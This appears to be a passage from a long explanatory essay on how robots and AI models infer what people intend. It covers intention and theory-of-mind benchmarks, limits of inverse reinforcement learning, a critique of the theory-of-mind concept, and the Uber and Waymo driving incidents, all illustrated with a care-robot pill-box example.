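The model IntentVLM has scored higher than people on a different video test, but under conditions that helped it considerably. The test, IntentQA, has 16,297 five-choice questions about 4,303 videos of everyday life. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose the videos in *IntentQA* to show similar actions that serve different purposes. For example, someone pointing to a cup may want water if they are at the dinner table, or may want the cup washed if it is in a full sink.

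*IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) splits the task into two stages. One vision-language model watches the video and proposes up to five goals that could explain it. A second model then ranks them by how well they fit what the person did. Zandonati and colleagues take a similar approach, but use a planner for the ranking instead of a trained model. IntentVLM answered 85.15% of the IntentQA test questions correctly, compared with 78.49% for people.

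However, that score comes from the second stage alone, in which the model chose among five answers that the test supplied. The robot in the kitchen won't have a list that is sure to include the visitor's real goal. When Rahimi and colleagues took the answers away and compared what the models wrote with the correct answer, the full two-stage method scored 19.2 out of 100 for shared words. A version they had trained to answer directly scored 13.2, but a small model with no special training scored 19.8. Counting shared words is crude, since "throwing out old medicine" and "disposing of expired pills" share none. But the two-stage method also scored lower than the small model on a measure of similar meaning, 34.7 against 41.0. These systems now seem much better at choosing the best explanation from a short list than at coming up with it.

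IntentVLM may also have reached 85% partly by learning how the right answers tend to sound, because the researchers trained it on thousands of questions from the same collection. Common sense helps with questions such as why a child put a spoon in his mouth. Li and colleagues found that a language model that never saw the videos got 51.55% right from the questions and answer choices alone, where guessing would give 20%.

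To test how much models rely on such clues, Li and colleagues made contrast sets, in which they replaced one of the wrong answers with a slightly altered copy of the right one. For example, "put keyboard on his lap" might appear next to "perch keyboard on his lap". In the hardest set, they replaced the verb with one of similar meaning.

| Who answered | Original questions | With a similar verb added | Relative decline |
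|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.5% | 76.2% | 3% |
| Li and colleagues' system with GPT-4 | 64.8% | 59.7% | 8% |
| The same system with the older InstructGPT | 60.7% | 53.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4 without the video | 54.6% | 54.0% | 1% |

The two systems that used the video lost more than people did, which suggests that they had matched the answers only loosely to what happened. But some of the altered answers are hardly wrong. In one video, a girl puts her hands on the floor before she stands up. The correct answer is "support herself", and a system lost the point for switching to "balance herself". A robot could make that mistake without harming anyone, but confusing "put the pills away" with "hid the pills" would matter much more. The models in the table are several generations old, and it would be useful to test IntentVLM on the same changes.

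### Will this end badly?

A robot can sometimes manage without knowing exactly what a person intends if it can tell that a situation is about to go wrong. *Bad Idea or Good Prediction?*, a Cornell study presented at the 2026 Human-Robot Interaction conference, tested whether AI models can predict this. According to the news site Infobae, the researchers showed six vision-language models short scenes, such as a toddler carrying an overfull cup of coffee, and asked whether each would end well or badly. The best openly available model was right 70% of the time, and the best closed model was right about 63% of the time, roughly the same as the average person.

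The researchers then showed the models only the faces of people who were watching the scenes. Accuracy fell to between 44.5% and 53.8%, about chance, and some models gave the same answer for every video. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were already old by the time of the conference, so newer ones may do better.

The gap between the best open model (70%) and the best closed one (63%) may not mean much. The team reused scenes from an earlier project, which is apparently the source of Bad Idea, a collection described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026). For that collection, 29 people watched 30 videos that stopped before the outcome. If the models were tested on the same 30, the gap is about two videos. The near-chance results from faces are more convincing because they held for all six models.

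The faces did contain useful information. Infobae reports that the same team had earlier trained models to predict the outcomes from viewers' expressions. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) also trained a model to detect a robot's mistakes from bystanders' reactions, recorded with a camera worn on the neck. It worked especially well on people whose reactions were already in its training data. A care robot that had learned the resident's expressions might notice her alarm when a visitor reaches for her pills, while an off-the-shelf model might miss it. The robot would then have a good reason to ask her about it, though her alarm wouldn't prove that the visitor was stealing.

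### Who saw what

Researchers can test reasoning about minds separately from vision by using simulated homes, where software records exactly what happened. MMToM-QA has 600 questions about what a person in a household believes or is looking for. MuMA-ToM has 900 questions about people who act and talk together. Both benchmarks combine video with text.

*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Jessica knows that a magazine is on the table but tells Kevin that it is in the bedroom cabinet. He looks there and finds nothing. A model that relies only on what Jessica said will infer that she was trying to help. To recognize that she was misleading him, it has to track what she knew when she spoke.

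Their method, PIP-ToM, keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard, said and did. It works out which parts of that record are relevant to each possible answer. What a person saw is evidence about her beliefs, for example, and what she did with that knowledge is evidence about her goals. The method then uses this evidence to adjust the scores from a form of Bayesian inverse planning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with and without the method.

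| Questions | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA: beliefs | 98.0 | 99.7 | 97.5 |
| MMToM-QA: goals | 49.7 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| MuMA-ToM: beliefs | 89.7 | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| MuMA-ToM: social goals, such as helping or hindering | 84.7 | 89.0 | 94.4 |
| MuMA-ToM: beliefs about another person's goal | 82.0 | 96.7 | 87.1 |

On MMToM-QA, GPT-5.4 without help answered questions about beliefs as well as people did, but it struggled with questions about goals. PIP-ToM nearly doubled its score on the goal questions. The method also raised the much older GPT-4o's overall score on MMToM-QA to 95%, so using a newer model isn't the only way to improve.

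Tracking who saw what explains only part of the gain. When Liao and colleagues let GPT-4o use the complete story instead of each person's own record, its score on goals dropped from 90.3% to 76%. When they kept the records but removed the step that decides which evidence bears on which answer, the score dropped to 70.5%, so a robot that knows what the visitor has seen can still misread his goal.

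Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, but they think these tests mostly measure how well a model keeps track of how a situation changes. In their method, a language model translates the story into a list of simple actions, such as "open" or "grab". An ordinary program then works through the list, rejects impossible actions and records how the situation changes. The language model reads this record and answers the question. GPT-4o scored 88.3% on MMToM-QA this way, compared with 61.4% when it reasoned through the story unaided. It scored 77.4% with the list of actions but without the program's checks.

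Yi and colleagues inspected 40 of the remaining errors on the two tests and found that 27 were mistakes in reasoning from a correct record. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. GPT-4o concluded that she was looking for chips, but if she had wanted them, she would probably have taken them. The model skipped this comparison, which is basic to inverse planning.

Whether these scores count as human level depends on which estimate of human accuracy one uses. GPT-4o with the record-keeping program scores higher on MMToM-QA than the 82.5% that Yi and colleagues report for people, but slightly lower than the 93% that Liao and colleagues report.

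It matters more for a robot that someone had to write the rules of the simulated world in advance. Yi and colleagues' program recognises seven actions: moving, opening, closing, grabbing, dropping, asking and telling. When the language model had to write the rules itself, its score on MMToM-QA fell to 74.9%. In a real kitchen, the robot would also need to recognise when someone slips a box up their sleeve or pretends to read a label. It would have to build its record of what happened from its own cameras too, and the models in EscherVerse went wrong most often when keeping track of events in video.

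### Answering and acting

A robot has to act on what it infers. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 300 tasks in which several AI agents share a simulated house. Each agent knows things the others don't, can enter only some of the rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. The first has to realise what the second doesn't know and tell it in time.

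Each run also ended with questions to the agents about one another's knowledge, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. Each model therefore has two scores on the same tasks, one for acting and one for answering. The 300 tasks are split evenly into a standard set and a hard set. The table gives the average percentage of successes in a single run.

| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: answering | Hard: acting | Hard: answering |
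|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

On the hard tasks, the models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average but rarely completed the tasks. None completed any task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what a partner knows without being able to use it.

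On the standard tasks, by contrast, five of the seven models acted at least as well as they answered questions, and Gemini-Flash did considerably better at acting. (Some runs of the last three models in the table didn't finish, and these count as failures.) Much of this difference probably comes from how the hard tasks were made. An AI agent wrote all the tasks from examples, and for the hard set 90% of the examples were tasks that leading models had failed to complete, compared with 80% for the standard set. This selected for tasks that are hard to carry out rather than for hard questions about beliefs, and every model answered the questions better on the hard set. The 57-point gap for Gemini-Pro is therefore a poor estimate of how far acting lags behind answering in general.

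Even so, results on the hard tasks show that a model can be good at one of the two abilities and poor at the other. Clumsiness in the simulated house doesn't seem to be the reason. Before accepting a task, the researchers checked that agents could complete it when every agent had all the information. They also traced 37 of the 40 failures they examined to poor coordination. In one, an agent that knew the right cabinet told its partners only after they had put the object in the wrong one. In another, an agent kept asking a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter.

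Similar failures would be easy to miss in a care robot until they did harm. Suppose the robot knows that the nurse gave a resident her evening dose at five and, if asked, would correctly say that a visitor doesn't know this. It might still fail to tell the visitor before the resident takes a second dose. A manufacturer that tested the robot only by asking it questions would not discover this failure.

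### Is this understanding?

In the classic test of whether someone can reason about beliefs, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves the room, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. The correct answer is that Bob will look in the box when he comes back, because he doesn't know that she has moved the ball. As Yi and colleagues recount, Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that newer language models solved many problems of this kind. Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that small changes to the stories could make models fail. The worry was that the models had learned the familiar plot, which appears in many psychology texts, without following who knew what.

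The same kind of change is easy to make in the kitchen. If the pill box is opaque, a visitor who hasn't opened it may wrongly believe it is full, but if it is transparent, he can see that it is empty. Anyone who follows the story will change their answer about what the visitor believes, but a system that has only learned how such stories usually go may not.

Ullman's results are now poor evidence about the best models. Leading models often pass the short tests, and GPT-5.4 scored 98% on the belief questions in MMToM-QA, which involve much longer sequences of events. The general worry that small changes in wording can alter a model's answers has held up better than the particular failures Ullman found. A different verb among the answer options still misled Li and colleagues' systems more than it misled people, and rewording the footbridge problem changed the judgements of much newer models.

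A model can also correctly predict what someone will do while being wrong about what people believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which Alice moves a ball out of a box without Bob seeing. The model correctly says that Bob will look in the box, but it gets wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. Bob should assume that she still thinks the ball is in the box. *OmniToM* tests for such errors by having models list all the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 stories. The best model scored 61.63% on a measure that penalises both missing and spurious beliefs, though few people could produce a complete list either. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote most of the reference lists after the researchers had checked its work against human lists for 21 stories, so the score partly measures agreement with that model. Still, the example shows why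 one correct answer is weak evidence that a model will get the next question right.

One reply is that a robot doesn't need deeper understanding as long as it reliably does the right thing. This is in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, and Juneja and colleagues adopt roughly this standard when they score what agents do instead of what they say. If a robot always warned visitors about a double dose in time, and never bothered those who already knew, the resident would have little reason to care whether it "really" understood them.

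This reply seems right when the question is whether to trust a robot with pills, but it requires someone to show that the robot will behave reliably in situations nobody has tested. A correct picture of who knows what is one of the best reasons to expect that reliability. A robot that relies on a shortcut will do well only until the shortcut fails, and success at a task doesn't rule out a shortcut. On EnactToM's standard tasks, Gemini-Flash did better at completing the task than at answering questions, so it may sometimes have done the right thing without tracking what its partners knew.

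None of the models has yet shown this kind of reliability, even in simulated homes. The video tests are also easier than judging intentions in a real kitchen. Gu and colleagues removed questions about ambiguous intentions from EscherVerse because they wanted answers that the video could support. Rahimi and colleagues assume that the person on camera isn't deceiving anyone or attempting the impossible. These choices are sensible for a test that needs correct answers, but they exclude cases such as a visitor who tries to trick the robot into thinking he is fetching the evening dose.

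## Why does behaviour alone not settle what a person wants?

People with different goals can do exactly the same things, so a robot could be wrong about what a person wants even if it never misread a video and always knew what each person had seen. To tell the goals apart, the robot needs something besides the behaviour, usually an assumption that a designer has made.

### The goal that nobody listed

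In the corridor calculation, three steps towards the front door raised the probability that the visitor was taking the pills for himself from 5% to 96%. The robot considered only one other goal, taking them to the resident in her bedroom. Suppose instead that the robot doesn't know where she is this evening, and that she sometimes sits in the garden, which people reach through the same front door. There are now three possible goals, with priors of 80% for the bedroom, 15% for the garden and 5% for the visitor himself.

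| Steps towards the front door | For himself | To the garden | To the bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| One | 16% | 49% | 35% |
| Two | 23% | 70% | 7% |
| Three | 25% | 74% | 1% |

The man's behaviour hasn't changed, but the probability of theft is now 25%, and it will stay at 25% however far he walks towards the door. A thief and a man on his way to the garden are equally likely to take each step, so the garden remains three times as likely as theft. Changing β doesn't alter that ratio. The robot would have to see which way he turns outside, or find out where the woman is.

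The arithmetic behind the 96% was correct, but the probabilities have to add up to 100% across the goals on the list. When the true goal is missing, its share goes to whichever listed goal predicts similar behaviour, in this case theft. Adding an entry for "something else" doesn't necessarily fix this, because the robot then needs a prediction of how a person doing something else would behave. Suppose it gives "something else" the garden's 15% and assumes that such a person steps either way at random. Theft then reaches 63% after three steps and 99% after ten, because a thief heads for the door more reliably than somebody wandering about.

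### A friend and a muddled enemy

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every possible situation could not identify the reward function from behaviour alone, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour. Listing more possible goals would not solve this problem.

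Armstrong and Mindermann show that the obvious response, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't pick out the right pair of reward function and planner. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce both together. Suppose the cabinet holds one box of the resident's current pills and one of expired pills, and a visitor brings her the current ones.

| Visitor | Value to him if she gets the current pills | Value if she gets the expired pills | How he chooses | What he brings |
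|---|---|---|---|---|
| A competent friend | +1 | −1 | Takes the box he values more | The current pills |
| A muddled enemy | −1 | +1 | Has the boxes mixed up, so takes the one he values less | The current pills |

The program for the enemy is the program for the friend with a couple of minus signs added, so the two are about equally simple. The same method works for any person. If planner p turns reward R into some behaviour, then the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour, where −p treats every reward function as p would treat its negative.

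Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd, such as that he values nothing and just behaves this way, or that he values doing whatever he happens to do. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that an explanation most people would accept has to be longer because it includes the details of human error. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can change how much they will pay for something, and apparently more so for chocolate than for wine.

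The results about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as flipping a sign take little code. This assumption seems mild. A designer could invent a language in which the right explanation was the shortest, but would need to know the right explanation first.

Most people would dismiss the muddled-enemy explanation, especially if the visitor brought the right box every evening for a month. That is sensible, but it relies on the belief that people usually succeed at easy things. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a *normative assumption*, and it can't be learned from observation alone. The choice formula already contains one, because it requires β to be positive. With a β of −1, a man who wants to take the pills to the bedroom would step towards the front door 88% of the time, just as a thief would with a β of 1, so we couldn't tell from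 any record of his steps which sign was right.

People face the same problem with one another, yet they often agree about what somebody is trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. A robot can use such assumptions too, but its designers have to put them in and therefore share responsibility for its conclusions.

### What remains open when the assumption is right

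Suppose a designer has chosen a planner and real people follow it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much an observer could then learn. They considered three standard planners: one that always acts optimally, one that follows the choice formula, and one that follows *maximum causal entropy*, which trades some reward for more varied behaviour. They assumed finitely many situations and actions, and an observer who knows the person's complete policy.

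Several reward functions can still fit the same behaviour, so researchers call the reward only *partially identifiable*. If we model the person with the choice formula or maximum causal entropy, these reward functions can differ in just two ways. One may add a bonus when the person enters a situation and subtract an amount that cancels it, after discounting, when the person leaves. Or it may shift reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Neither difference matters if the setting stays the same, because all the reward functions that fit rank every policy in the same order. If the person instead acts optimally, the reward functions that fit agree on which policies are best but may rank the others differently.

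Relying on behaviour alone becomes a problem when a robot applies what it has learned to a new situation. Suppose pressing a button on a dispenser releases a white or a blue pill with equal probability. Ann values a white pill at 10 and a blue one at 0, while Ben values them the other way round. Pressing the button is worth 5 to each of them on average, so if walking away is worth 4, they both press it. A robot could watch them use this machine for a year without learning that their preferences differ. If somebody then refills it with white pills only, Ann presses the button and Ben walks away.

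Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions lead to results, however small, reward functions that explained the old behaviour equally well can differ by as much as their measure allows. The same is true if the robot applies the reward with a different *discount rate*, which determines how much less a reward is worth when it arrives later. These are worst cases. What a robot learned about a nurse in one kitchen may well hold in the next, but her behaviour in the first kitchen can't guarantee it.

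### What happens when it is slightly wrong

No model of how people turn goals into actions is exact, so it matters how much harm a small error does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures this harm on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred reward ranks all policies as the true one does. At 0.5, the two rewards are nearly unrelated. If the observer is wrong by any amount about the person's discount rate, or about how actions lead to results, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The proofs allow any reward function. Skalse and Abate note that ruling some out in advance might help, as long as the true one is not among them.

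By contrast, they find that a wrong β does not change the ranking. Their observer knows the exact probability of every action, so a wrong β only stretches or shrinks the inferred reward. In the corridor, the robot has seen three steps, and β determines how much each of them counts, so halving β cut the figure for theft from its original 96% to 51%.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also start with a negative result. In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, they can construct an imaginary person for any set of recorded actions. This person is arbitrarily close to the robot's model and the recorded actions are the most likely ones for them, but the robot gets their reward badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. However, the person has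 to be unusual at exactly the actions the robot recorded, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

Their good news needs two assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the data best. The other, called *strong log-concavity*, roughly means that raising the reward for an option never makes a person who already prefers it switch to something else. If chocolate gets better, a chocolate lover doesn't start choosing vanilla. The average squared error in the reward is then at most

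(2/c) × D

where D measures how far the person's real choices differ from the model's, averaged over the situations the person meets, and c measures how strongly log-concavity holds. A better model of people therefore gives a tighter limit on the error. Hong and colleagues admit that even some simple navigation problems violate the log-concavity assumption.

The researchers also tested the idea on the game Lunar Lander, in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The computer had to infer where the pad was from how the craft flew. Ten people played, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the computer's model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to one that flew like these people, its estimate of the pad's location became more accurate. They saw no sign that a small mistake in the model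 caused a very large error in the estimate.

Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases no single reward fits best, and that the numerical distance between reward functions is a poor measure of error because two close functions can lead to opposite behaviour. Both objections seem fair, but the two sets of results don't conflict. Skalse and Abate consider what could go wrong across every conceivable reward function, while the Lunar Lander test had one unknown number in an otherwise known task. A care robot with a short list of goals is closer to the Lunar Lander case, so modest errors about how people walk may do it little harm, although the 96% also came from a short list.

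### Predicting without explaining

A robot might not need to know what someone wants if it could predict what they will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how far this is possible for AI agents. An observer sees an agent's decisions, the circumstances and how well things turned out. They assume that the agent picks whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best, and that it is *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the setting where the observer watches it.

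In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose illness also depends on their blood pressure. It has learned exactly what each treatment does. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models the AI might have, which both fit everything the observer has seen but favour different treatments for the new patients. Given those observations, the advantage the AI sees in the second treatment could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

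Bellot and colleagues' theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision after someone fixes part of the setting in this way. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old data. They also show that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone how harmful or fair an AI believes its decisions to be. If the same is true of people, this is a problem for a robot that assigns blame, because the people who judged Cushman's welding stories gave the most weight to whether the person in the story believed harm would follow.

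A visitor is probably harder to predict than one of these agents. He may be wrong about what his actions will do even in a familiar kitchen, and the robot can't see how pleased he is with the result.

### Visitors who don't fit the model

The corridor calculation assumes that the man keeps the same goal throughout. Suppose he takes three steps towards the front door and then three steps back. The steps cancel out, and the robot returns to its original estimate. He may have set off to steal the pills and changed his mind, or he may have gone to look for the woman in the garden and then remembered that she was in bed. A model in which goals can change, such as one that Baker and colleagues tested, would allow for the turn but couldn't identify the goal he had given up, which most people would want to know before trusting him with the cabinet key.

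A thief who understands the calculation can exploit it by walking towards the bedroom and then pocketing the pills outside her door. With the original two goals, three steps towards the bedroom lower the probability of theft from 5% to about one in 7,700. A designer could add a third goal, "stealing while looking helpful", with a prior of 1% taken from the 5% for theft. The probability of theft would then fall to about 1% as he walked to the bedroom, but no lower, because a thief pretending to help walks the same way as a helper. This estimate is better than one in 7,700, but the steps rule out only thieves who don't pretend to help.

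Other people mislead the robot without trying to. Suppose a visitor uses a wheelchair, and the direct way to the bedroom has a step in it. He heads towards the front door because the ramp starts near there, and the ramp is the shortest route he can use. A robot that considers the original two goals and assumes that everyone can manage the step will again assign a 96% probability to theft. Giving him a lower β would not fix this, because it would treat him as careless when he has chosen well, and it would only delay the false conclusion. The robot is wrong about what his actions can achieve, which is one of the errors for which Skalse and Abate found no guarantee.

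Words can mislead a robot as well. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, so she expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, and doesn't think to say that she wants to. A guide that sends her by metro does what she asked, but she misses the parts of the trip she was looking forward to. In the paper's approach, the robot works out which places the person would think unavoidable and, if it can't include them all, asks which ones matter. This relies on a set of possible pictures of the city that includes hers, so the robot could go wrong here too if hers is missing.

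### Whose mind is the standard?

Elmadagli and Renoux (2026) think that robotics has based its model of people on too few of them. Their paper, *Theory of Whose Mind?*, presented at the 2026 Human-Robot Interaction conference, argues that the field should abandon the concept of theory of mind.

Psychologists developed the concept of theory of mind largely by contrasting autistic children, who supposedly lacked this ability, with other children. Elmadagli and Renoux call this circular, because researchers defined the ability partly by its supposed absence in one group. They also doubt the false-belief tasks used to test it, which many autistic people pass and many non-autistic people fail. The tasks depend heavily on complex language, and deaf children whose hearing families don't sign fluently tend to do worse than deaf children whose parents are native signers. When autistic people's scores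 improve, parents and teachers don't report a matching improvement in everyday social life.

Autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, which the autistic scholar Damian Milton calls the *double empathy problem*. In one study that Elmadagli and Renoux cite, non-autistic people struggled to read autistic people's mental states from their behaviour. A visitor may avoid eye contact and ignore a robot's greeting simply because he finds eye contact and greetings uncomfortable. If the robot learned from people who mostly behave that way when they have something to hide, it will treat his behaviour as suspicious. Elmadagli and Renoux add that research on human-robot interaction draws mainly on Western, educated, able-bodied and neurotypical people.

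Even the theory's critics agree that robots need to handle false beliefs and take people's perspectives to work with them, and they want that research to continue under other names. A robot can keep track of whether a visitor knows about the five o'clock dose without its designers holding any view about autism, so the ability can still be useful even if the criticism of the theory is right.

A defender of the concept could also argue that a robot that stopped inferring intentions would still need some way to respond to the visitor. If it relied on rules about normal behaviour instead, it might be harsher on people who behave unusually, because it couldn't consider that they might have an innocent reason.

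This reply works better against the call to give up the concept than against the complaint about whose behaviour counts as normal. Renaming the software wouldn't help the man in the wheelchair, but a manufacturer could help him by counting false accusations separately for different groups of people. If 2% of visitors use wheelchairs and the robot wrongly suspects half of them, its overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which is easy to miss.

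### What the technical replies buy

The most direct way to narrow the possibilities is to assume more about how people go wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that treating a short-sighted planner as someone who makes random mistakes led to very poor inferences about what that person wanted. But in many cases, knowing the type of irrationality was enough for much better inferences, even with the wrong figure for how strong it was. This could help a robot that looks after one resident for years and can learn that she seldom plans beyond the next few minutes. It would help less with a stranger, whose type of irrationality the robot would have to guess.

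Another approach is to learn from people whose goals are already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a model on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Nobody has to specify how people plan, and the behaviour can be clumsy or even just a gesture that indicates a goal without achieving it. The method came close to the highest possible score on an earlier test with flawed demonstrators, and it worked on simulated robot-arm tasks such as picking up and placing an object. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, the method makes the best possible use of the observed behaviour.

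This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result because somebody has labelled the goals, which supplies the missing information. But the people in the training data must behave like the people the robot will meet. Real thieves don't volunteer for labelled recordings, and actors who play thieves may walk differently. Even the best use of the evidence can also leave a person's goal uncertain. If thieves take the same steps as people going to the garden, and the training data contain one thief for every three such people, the best estimate of the probability of theft is still 25%.

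A robot can distinguish goals that look the same in one setting by observing people in another. Earlier research had shown that two sufficiently different settings can be enough to remove the ambiguity that Ann and Ben illustrate. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed an algorithm to choose the settings. An expert first demonstrates the task in each available setting. The algorithm then repeatedly picks the setting that should reveal most about what is still uncertain. In their experiments, it learned an equally useful reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however many settings there are to choose from.

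The pill box example shows why this works. Suppose the house also has a patio door to the garden at the bedroom end of the corridor. If the visitor knows it is unlocked, he has no reason to go to the garden by the front door. Three steps towards the front door would then bring the probability of theft back to 96%, even with the garden on the list.

However, Villin and colleagues assume an expert who acts almost optimally, with a known level of randomness, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The expert's mistakes add an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. Some differences between rewards may also stay hidden in every available setting. Adding more settings doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either, since the muddled enemy could be muddled in all of them. A robot that rearranges the doors to test a visitor is already treating him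 as a suspect, and he hasn't agreed to be part of an experiment. He may also come only once.

If the ambiguity remains, a robot can at least take it into account when it acts. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most methods more or less arbitrarily choose one of the rewards that fit the evidence and proceed as if it were true. They propose choosing the action whose worst result, across all the rewards that fit, is the least bad. They also calculate how bad that result could be, and call this the *uninformativeness* of the evidence. If it is too high, the designer has to get more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. The method protects people only if the true reward is among those the robot considers, so a robot whose candidate rewards all leave out the garden could still choose the wrong action.

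## What happens where machines already judge what people intend?

In traffic, chatbot conversations and shops, machines already act on guesses about what people are trying to do. Misreading someone's intention is only one possible cause of a machine's mistakes. A car may fail to recognise what is in front of it or follow a bad rule about when to brake, and better guesses about people's goals would fix neither problem.

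### A pedestrian without a goal

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the software predicted where people and vehicles would go.

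The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects, so it treated them as standing still. It also assigned pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk, though it might predict a crossing from their speed if it kept recognising them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions.

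It never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. The table shows some of its guesses.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
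| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The wrong classes were a failure of perception, but the list of goals was also faulty because it left out crossing the road here, much as the corridor robot's list left out the garden. Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its trainee operators practised for jaywalkers on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely.

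The software didn't need a deep understanding of the woman to avoid her. She was walking across the road, and if the software had projected her movement forward, it would probably have predicted much sooner that she would enter the car's path. Assuming that a cyclist in a lane intends to follow it may have been worse than assuming nothing about her goal.

Other failures had nothing to do with the pedestrian's intention. When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. By then the braking that Uber allowed couldn't prevent the crash, and in that situation the system was designed only to sound an alarm and slow the car gently. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's distraction by her phone, and found that an attentive operator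 would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor safety procedures, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

Uber later added jaywalking to the goals its software could predict for pedestrians, kept each object's history when the software reclassified it, removed the delay and left Volvo's braking on. In the company's own simulation, the new software predicted the woman's crossing and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which prevented the crash. That is encouraging, but Uber was replaying a crash it already knew in detail. Because it tested several changes at once, the simulation can't show how much the new goal contributed.

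### Patrol cars, cones and a hidden officer

On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi tried to get around California Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway to clear debris. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, officers blocked the taxi with their vehicles, and it then stayed back. The day before, three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on another freeway. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

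The patrol-car incident looks like a failure to read intention. Most drivers who see patrol cars spread across a freeway at low speed understand that the officers want everyone to stay behind them. It isn't clear whether Waymo's software misinterpreted what the officers were doing, or detected only some slow vehicles and had no rule against passing them. A rule against overtaking a traffic break would have been enough here, since it would have kept the car behind the officers even without information about the debris.

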